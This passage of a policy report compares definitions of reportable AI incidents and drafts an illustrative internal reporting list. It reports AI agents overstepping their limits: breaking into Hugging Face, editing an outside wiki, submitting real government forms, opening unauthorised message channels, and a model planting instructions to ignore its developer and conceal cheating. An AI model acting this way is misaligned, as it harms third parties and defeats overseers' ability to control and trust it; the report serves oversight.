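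An event can count even if nobody is hurt. The agencies' examples include contacting outsiders without authorisation, making unauthorised financial transactions and exploiting a weakness that a person introduced by mistake. Because of the word "implicit", an event would probably also count when the prompt was loosely worded, as in Anthropic's hacking tests, where the testers obviously intended to keep the agent offline.

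An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide text in a web page that tells an agent reading it to send out a password file. If the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. The same applies to a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave when it receives a secret signal.

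This exclusion makes sense for investigators, who need to look for an attacker in one case and a fault in the agent's behaviour in the other. It is less helpful on the first day, when an engineer who sees an agent send out a file may not know whether a hidden instruction prompted it. Finding out could take weeks. A company that wanted quick reports could treat every such action as uninstructed until someone found an attacker. The definition also leaves out most misuse signals, because a person who tells a model to do harm has instructed it.

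Under the reporting practices, the company first notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach another target. By that standard, OpenAI should have contacted the host of the German wiki long before September. The company also files any legally required reports, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA. It can then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. It also publishes information where appropriate. The practices themselves set no deadline comparable to California's 15 days.

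NIST plans further work on terminology. It plans to update its main guide to incident response following a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's account of the agency's workshop report. NIST has set no deadlines. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. This division resembles OpenAI's separate handling of security and misalignment. The Hugging Face breach would fit both parts, so companies would need a rule for such events.

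### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House made a broader demand. Anthropic had disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real form on the State Department's website when the copy failed to load, and submitted it there. The model sent 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

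According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", a line also reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Neither article includes a definition of an incident, and without one engineers have to guess which events to disclose.

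The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the missing process for labs to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, used the visa forms to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027.

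Michael reported progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But the administration had not announced any reporting requirement by then. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and agreed dates for appointing auditors and setting up internal controls. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a definition of an incident or a reporting process.

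The administration has also considered making it safer to report, but accounts of a November meeting disagree about whom this would protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a request that agencies limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies will report serious security incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The relief Geller describes would help a company like Hugging Face but would do little to encourage an AI developer to report its own agents.

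### Four events under each definition

The table applies each definition to the visa forms, two of the 2026 cases and a hypothetical test result that alarms staff but has no effect outside the company. Answers marked "official" come from a public authority. The others are inferences from the wording, made as if every rule had existed at the time.

| Definition | German wiki posts | Hugging Face breach | Visa forms | Alarming test result |
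|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably not; the Commission received a report from OpenAI (official) but has not said that one was required | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not | Probably, within 5 days | Probably not | No |
| California, critical safety incident | Probably not | No (official) | No | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
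| New York, from 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| Federal guidance, control incident (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Probably | A near miss if an agent came close to breaking a control; otherwise no |
| White House demand | Probably | Probably | Yes (official) | Unclear |

The visa forms have a "yes" in the last row because Clayton used the case to justify better reporting. Under the federal guidance, someone could still argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant", or that the model was instructed to submit a form and merely chose the wrong copy. Both arguments seem weak, since the testers had set up a practice copy to avoid sending anything to the government.

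A jump in capability alone isn't reportable under any of these definitions, except perhaps the White House's. Suppose a model unexpectedly finds dozens of new software flaws in a sealed test. No agent has broken a rule and nobody has suffered harm. In California, the finding might appear in the company's next summary of catastrophic risks, up to three months later.

### What a harm threshold gains and loses

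Harm-based definitions have an advantage where breaking the rule carries a penalty, because a company that risks a fine is entitled to know what it must report, and a death is much easier to establish than a "significant" action. SB 53, for example, allows civil fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI. The federal agencies could use a broader definition partly because nobody can be fined for misreading it.

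A high threshold also spares officials trivial reports, such as the useless calls that the NRC's 1980 rule produced. An office that received even a small share of the harmless transcripts that AI monitors flag could miss the important ones. Companies might also investigate less thoroughly if they had to report every oddity they found to a regulator that could sue them.

The figures now public make the worry about the volume of reports less convincing. If all of Bonta's 80 known incidents at OpenAI had been reportable, the state would have received 80 reports, a tiny fraction of what European aviation authorities handle each year. The true number would be higher, because the 80 include only events that somebody found and recognised, but a few specialists could cope unless it were far higher.

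The main problem with harm thresholds is that they make an event reportable only after harm has occurred, and none of the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in had hurt anyone. Even a broader definition would not have helped much under California's deadline. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face, to report it. Under a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by 30 June.

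A harm threshold also works against SB 53's purpose. The legislature wrote that timely reports would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and Ziosi describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. California's definition excluded the most informative AI incident of 2026, and the state learned of it only because the companies involved disclosed it publicly.

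SB 53 doesn't generally make signs of misuse reportable either. A user's plan to shoot people in a school would not normally become a critical safety incident, even if he carried it out. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, well below the law's threshold of 50, and nobody had lost control of the model.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

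### Proposed changes

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that OpenAI had opposed the law as a bill and argued for a national policy instead. Under its new proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

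The word "could" is an improvement because staff would not have to wait for harm. But an event must meet both parts of the definition. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, while the wiki posts and visa forms probably would not, since anyone could edit the wiki and the visa website accepted forms from the public. The message board might not qualify either, because it was on OpenAI's own systems. The quoted wording also requires monitoring without expressly requiring a report. California could adopt it in full and still not learn of most of the events that preceded the attack.

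Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The evaluators' duty could apply before any harm occurred. It would also give the government a second source of reports, as aviation's overlapping lists do, although evaluators could report only what the company let them see.

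Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. If the draft defined a major incident as narrowly as California does, states could lose the option of writing a broader definition. Several competing bills are before Congress. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary, notes that an earlier federal bill on AI incident reporting has stalled and that no federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government.

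All these proposals focus on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that smaller models can be dangerous too. They point to a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Such a worm could do serious damage, but SB 53 would not require the model's developer to report it, because the law only encourages reports about models below the 10²⁶ threshold.

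## How a list of reportable AI events could be written

An AI company can write a list of reportable events without waiting for a law. Legal definitions set only the minimum that the company must tell the authorities, and it can ask its staff to report much more internally. OpenAI did part of this in September 2026, when it published rules for deciding which cases of misalignment to make public.

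### OpenAI's rules for disclosing misalignment

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a possible case of misalignment. The company defines this broadly, as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Its safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. They put the case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

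| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, for instance because OpenAI may have to notify a third party | None |

The targets are much shorter than the 38 to 114 days OpenAI took to publish its first six cases. But there is no target for the cases most likely to matter to outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone to the large investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The German wiki case probably would have too, since the wiki belonged to someone else.

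The framework also allows employees to flag a case but doesn't require them to. An engineer who assumes an odd network request is a quirk of the test can leave it unreported without breaking a rule. OpenAI seems to regard the current criteria as provisional. According to The Indian Express, the company plans to develop more objective ones with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report such cases to the US government.

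OpenAI's separate *Raising Concerns Policy* has wording that would suit a list of reportable events. It gives examples of misconduct, invites reports of misconduct it doesn't list, and asks staff who are unsure whether something qualifies to "tell us anyway". AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. However, the policy mainly covers misconduct by people, and an AI agent can post on a stranger's website without anyone at the company breaking a rule.

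### A trial of escalation criteria on ten incidents

Drafters can test criteria on past incidents before anyone has to rely on them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their own criteria this way in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Those criteria are for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, so an engineer could not use them unchanged, but several of the results also apply to a company's list.

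They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, such as public health and finance. To stay in, a criterion had to matter to the decision, have a precedent elsewhere, and be something that people could assess with the information they would realistically have. The researchers kept nine of the 27, folded nine into those, and dropped the other nine. The type and severity of harm share a number, which leaves eight criteria:

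1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is not in a field that existing rules exclude, such as military use.
3. It meets a condition for immediate escalation: a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together.
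5. It caused a recognised type of harm, at level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic").
6. Containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
7. It did permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

They dropped several criteria, including intent, because people sorting an incident can rarely establish it. International health rules likewise require a country to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. This supports leaving an agent's motives out of a company's list. It also counts against the US federal guidance's use of "uninstructed" as part of the test for a first report.

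Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented cases, asking at each stage what evidence was available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage with Claude by hackers linked to the Chinese state; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
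| Alert other countries | An exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on incidents with a clear beginning and an obvious role for AI. The espionage case, for example, qualified for immediate escalation. Grouping incidents by root cause changed the rating of the deepfakes. Users made about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak, and an assessor who judged each image alone would have rated it at level 2 or 3. Moltbook met the near-miss criterion because researchers had got into the database in under three minutes but little harm had followed.

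The school shooting is apparently the Tumbler Ridge case. It did not meet the first criterion because AI did not cause the attack, and OpenAI had only been in a position to warn someone. Companies should not require that AI caused anything for an event to be on their lists, because that would exclude many misuse signals.

The study also found that distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity match none of the quantified descriptions of severe harm in existing severity scales. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine categories. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both cases met the severity criterion once they had grouped the individual events. This is hard to reconcile with the scores, and the decision to escalate probably rested on the assessors' own view that the total harm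 was severe.

Loss of control must be escalated immediately whatever the harm, so the severity scale does not apply. But the only such case in the trial, the agent that attacked the maintainer, ended as an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, which would make it hard to tell whether a developer had lost control.

Psychological harm is also hard to define as a reportable event because it has no start or end. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counts as a reportable event, the company would have to report it every week, and if it doesn't, nobody has to report it at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies report abnormal rises in the rate, much as banks expect a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. This requires a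 reliable baseline and agreed categories, but Anthropic currently measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations, which only partly overlaps with what OpenAI counts.

Ten cases are too few to establish how reliable the criteria are, and other assessors might have made different judgements. None of the ten was a harmless oddity, so the trial also provides little evidence about false alarms. Its more general conclusion still seems sound. A trigger depends on a definition, which is useful only if someone has the data to apply it. The developer is usually the only one with data from before any harm occurs, and Gomez and colleagues point out that it also has the least incentive to report.

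### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the AI governance think tank published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in US states and the EU:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
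- require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The proposals on near misses and on internal use would change which events are reportable. Together they would probably have covered the agents' message board at OpenAI. The other five proposals concern evidence, investigation and what happens afterwards. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities in the Hugging Face case, but that EU rules did not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

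Making AI agents easier to identify would also help outsiders report incidents. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI did not tell it whose they were until four days later.

### Parts of a workable scheme

A good trigger is one an engineer can check in a log. Numerical thresholds help where a yes or no is not enough. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on computer failures at financial firms, uses thresholds such as more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption or more than €100,000 in losses. A bank can measure all of these, and they are far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

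The first report should be short. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem how much a company should have to say about causes at the start. The European Commission asks for relatively little at first and leaves definite root causes to the final report. That is sensible for internal reports too, because an engineer who has to explain an event before she can report it will probably report it late. In her first report, she could give the time, what the agent did and where to find the log.

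No drafter can foresee everything, so the scheme also needs a catch-all clause for unlisted serious events and a rule to report when unsure. OpenAI's misconduct policy includes both in a couple of sentences.

An internal log should sit below the list, where anyone can record an oddity without classifying it, as workers at nuclear plants do. Most entries would stay in the log. Software would have to write and sort much of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, in its widest search for the break-ins, the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. At ten minutes per transcript, human review would have taken about 1.5 million hours, or more than 750 working years.

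A triage group should receive the reports, and none of its members should be on the team that built the test or has to meet its deadline. The group can compare projects and combine events with the same cause, as the EU's financial rules require. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. For a company, one report with a running count is probably enough, as long as a sudden rise in the count triggers a new report.

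Someone outside the company should occasionally check the triage group's work, because even preparing for an outside reader can reveal gaps. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search for break-ins had been incomplete.

The company should revise the list on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and after any serious event that the list did not cover. Sidhu and colleagues warn that frequent changes to categories make it hard to compare periods. Keeping the raw log would reduce this problem, because staff could reclassify old events under the new wording.

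### An illustrative list

The list below is an illustration written for this report, and its numbers are invented. No company or regulator uses it. The duty officer is the member of the triage group who is on call.

| Kind of event | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | A score on a test of dangerous capabilities falls outside the range that testers wrote down before the run | Triage group | 24 hours |
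| Evaluation result | A model mentions being tested in a larger share of runs than the test plan allows for | Triage group | 72 hours |
| Agent behaviour | An agent reaches any address outside a sealed environment, or staff find an open connection that an agent could have used | Duty officer | 4 hours |
| Agent behaviour | An agent uses a password, key or account that its task did not supply | Duty officer | 4 hours |
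| Agent behaviour | An agent changes or submits anything on an outside organisation's system that its written task does not name | Duty officer, then the organisation | 4 hours, then 72 hours |
| Agent behaviour | Agents exchange messages through a channel that their task did not provide | Triage group | 24 hours |
| Agent behaviour | An agent alters, deletes or switches off a log or monitor | Duty officer | 4 hours |
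| Misuse signal | The company bans an account over suspected violence or weapons-making | A reviewer who did not decide on the ban | 24 hours |
| Misuse signal | One account reaches ten refused requests about biological or chemical weapons in 30 days | Misuse reviewer | 72 hours |
| Failed safeguard | A required filter or monitor has been off or missing for more than 24 hours | Duty officer | 4 hours |

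All the deadlines, including the 72 hours for telling an outside organisation, run from when a person or an automated monitor first notices the event, and nobody has to rule out an innocent explanation before reporting it. Four hours should be short enough for the person who saw the event to make the report, which is why the NRC chose the same period.

Hacking tests need an exception, because an agent in such a test may be supposed to steal passwords. An action would not be reportable if the written test plan listed it and it stayed inside the test's own network. Nuclear plants have a similar exception for safety system starts that a procedure lists in advance.

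Several entries correspond to what went wrong in the Hugging Face case. The entry on messages is separate because a rule that covered only security breaches could have missed the agents' message board. OpenAI later clarified that the agents had not needed to exploit any vulnerability to set it up.

The entry on banned accounts only ensures that someone who did not make the original decision reviews the case. It does not require the company to call the police. Such a review might have changed nothing at Tumbler Ridge, since about a dozen employees had already discussed the account.

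### Two past cases and a harmless anomaly

The German wiki incident is a useful test because it does not fit cleanly into the reporting categories of the EU's Code of Practice, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. On the illustrative list, a single edit is reportable as a change to an outside organisation's system, and a second agent's reply as a message through an unauthorised channel.

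Under this list, if the person who visited the wiki from OpenAI's network on 21 June recognised the agents' edits, the duty officer would have heard within four hours and the wiki's host by 24 June. The host was still waiting for OpenAI to contact him on 9 September, 77 days after that deadline. The list would have shortened the four weeks before the visit only if a monitor was already looking for such edits. OpenAI's leaders could also have ignored an internal deadline, though they would have had to break a written rule.

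Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police exposes a weakness in the draft. The agent was making up its own exercises, so its written task named no organisations. Read literally, the list makes every form it submitted reportable, possibly a great many. The company could avoid this by using copies of websites, or by requiring the triage group to approve any test that can send forms to strangers. Either measure would have made someone think about the problem before the first run.

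With the list, nobody has to decide whether Claude disobeyed its instructions, because the submission is reportable either way. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, so it would have had to tell the police by 1 October instead of 7 October, which saves only 6 of the 81 days. To save more, the company would need software that checks outgoing forms against the list. This is feasible because sending a form leaves a record on the network.

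As an example of a harmless anomaly, suppose a tester expects a new model to score between 25% and 40% on a set of dangerous chemistry questions, but it scores 58%. The tester reports this within 24 hours, and the triage group asks her to mark 20 answers by hand. She finds that a new grading script counts blank answers as correct. She corrects the script, the score falls to 33%, and the group closes the report.

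This might take two people an hour each. Twenty such reports a week would take 40 hours, about one full-time job. Some of that work would be useful, because the triage group could warn other teams that use the same script. But most reports of this kind would lead to nothing, and the company would have to accept that when it adopted the list.

### Floods of trivial reports

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a paper on money laundering by the economist Előd Takáts, explains how reports can become useless. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and can be fined for not reporting one that turns out to be criminal. A bank knows more about its customers than the government does, so its reports are valuable mainly because they single out a few transactions from the rest.

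In simplified form, a bank files a report if

probability of a fine for not reporting × size of the fine > cost of filing.

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $50 and the fine for failing to file one is $1 million. The bank will report any transaction with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a fine. If the government raises the fine to $50 million, the cut-off drops to 1 in 1 million, and the bank reports nearly everything. The government then learns almost as little as if the bank had reported nothing, because it cannot tell which transactions the bank suspected.

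Takáts found that the American experience was consistent with the model. Banks filed many more reports after the authorities toughened enforcement in the early 2000s, but prosecutions for money laundering did not rise to match. This evidence is suggestive, but much else changed in American law enforcement after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report.

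A list of named events removes some of the incentive to over-report that Takáts describes. A bank must guess which transactions will later look suspicious, so it can easily protect itself by filing extra reports. An AI company that has to report every connection from a sealed environment gains nothing by also reporting slow test runs. The catch-all clause and the rule to report when unsure bring back the incentive, since both depend on judgement. A company or regulator should therefore punish people for failing to report a listed event, but not for honestly misjudging an unlisted one. This argument follows from Takáts's model, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

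A fee might discourage a company from sending junk reports to a regulator, but inside the company it would only add to the personal drawbacks of reporting that already keep engineers quiet.

The evidence better supports removing bad entries later, as the NRC and the NTSB both did. Sidhu and colleagues list how to balance sensitive monitoring against alert fatigue as an open problem, so an AI company should expect to get its first thresholds wrong.

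### Events that nobody put on the list

None of the ten illustrative entries clearly covers the case of an unreleased OpenAI model that inserted instructions into summaries of its own work. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that in one instance the instructions were to disregard OpenAI's orders and conceal cheating. The model did not touch an outside system, and it is debatable whether a misleading summary counts as altering a log.

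An engineer would have to report the summaries under the catch-all clause. At the next revision, the company could add an entry such as "a model inserts unrequested instructions into a summary". Lists should grow this way, but there is little evidence that catch-all clauses work. Aviation and nuclear power both have them, but the European Commission's evaluation could not separate mandatory reports from voluntary ones or count those that came through a catch-all.

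A list may also make people less alert to events it leaves out, as apparently happened at some of the American hospitals in the 2012 study. But hospitals in the study that had no list and told staff to report everything also missed many events. A low-threshold log should help by letting people record events that aren't on the list, though no study has measured whether it does.

### Wording an event to stay below the line

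A team that wants to avoid a report can describe an event in milder terms, much as some hospital staff labelled harmful incidents as harmless. This is harder when the reporting trigger refers to logs, because a team that calls a network connection "minor" still cannot easily deny that it happened.

Teams could instead manipulate the conditions they set beforehand. A tester who writes down an expected range of 0% to 100% will never have an unexpected result, and a test plan that authorises "any website" makes every website part of the task. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers across the industry will similarly set their own baselines for harm if nobody agrees on common ones. The triage group should therefore approve ranges and test plans before a run, and regularly reopen a random sample of events that teams closed themselves.

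The NRC's audits of nuclear plants' internal logs are a precedent for these checks, although nobody has measured how much difference the audits make. An AI company that let each team keep its own log would have no one to check the logs as the NRC's inspectors do.

### Reports as evidence in court

Lawyers may object to the whole scheme. As Hoefer notes, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need these details to prevent the same failure, but plaintiffs and prosecutors could use them against the company. This risk is real, as California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

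GovAI proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. The rise in European aviation reports after the 2014 law is somewhat encouraging, though nobody knows how much of it came from protecting reporters. That law mainly protects individual pilots and mechanics, whereas an AI developer would want protection for the company itself. This is a bigger concession, because an injured outsider may have no one else to sue. SB 53's exemption from public records law gives companies only a small part of that protection.

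Transcripts and network logs of an event exist whether or not anyone reports it. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that companies preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and GovAI wants the law to specify what they must keep. If companies keep these records, an internal report mainly adds the date someone noticed the event. That date can be very damaging to a company that then did nothing for two months, but it can help a company that acted the same day.

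A written list creates a legal risk, because a plaintiff can point to an entry that staff ignored. The company can reduce this risk somewhat by limiting first reports to observed facts and leaving causes and blame to the later investigation. But its lawyers would be right to warn that adopting a list and then neglecting it is dangerous.
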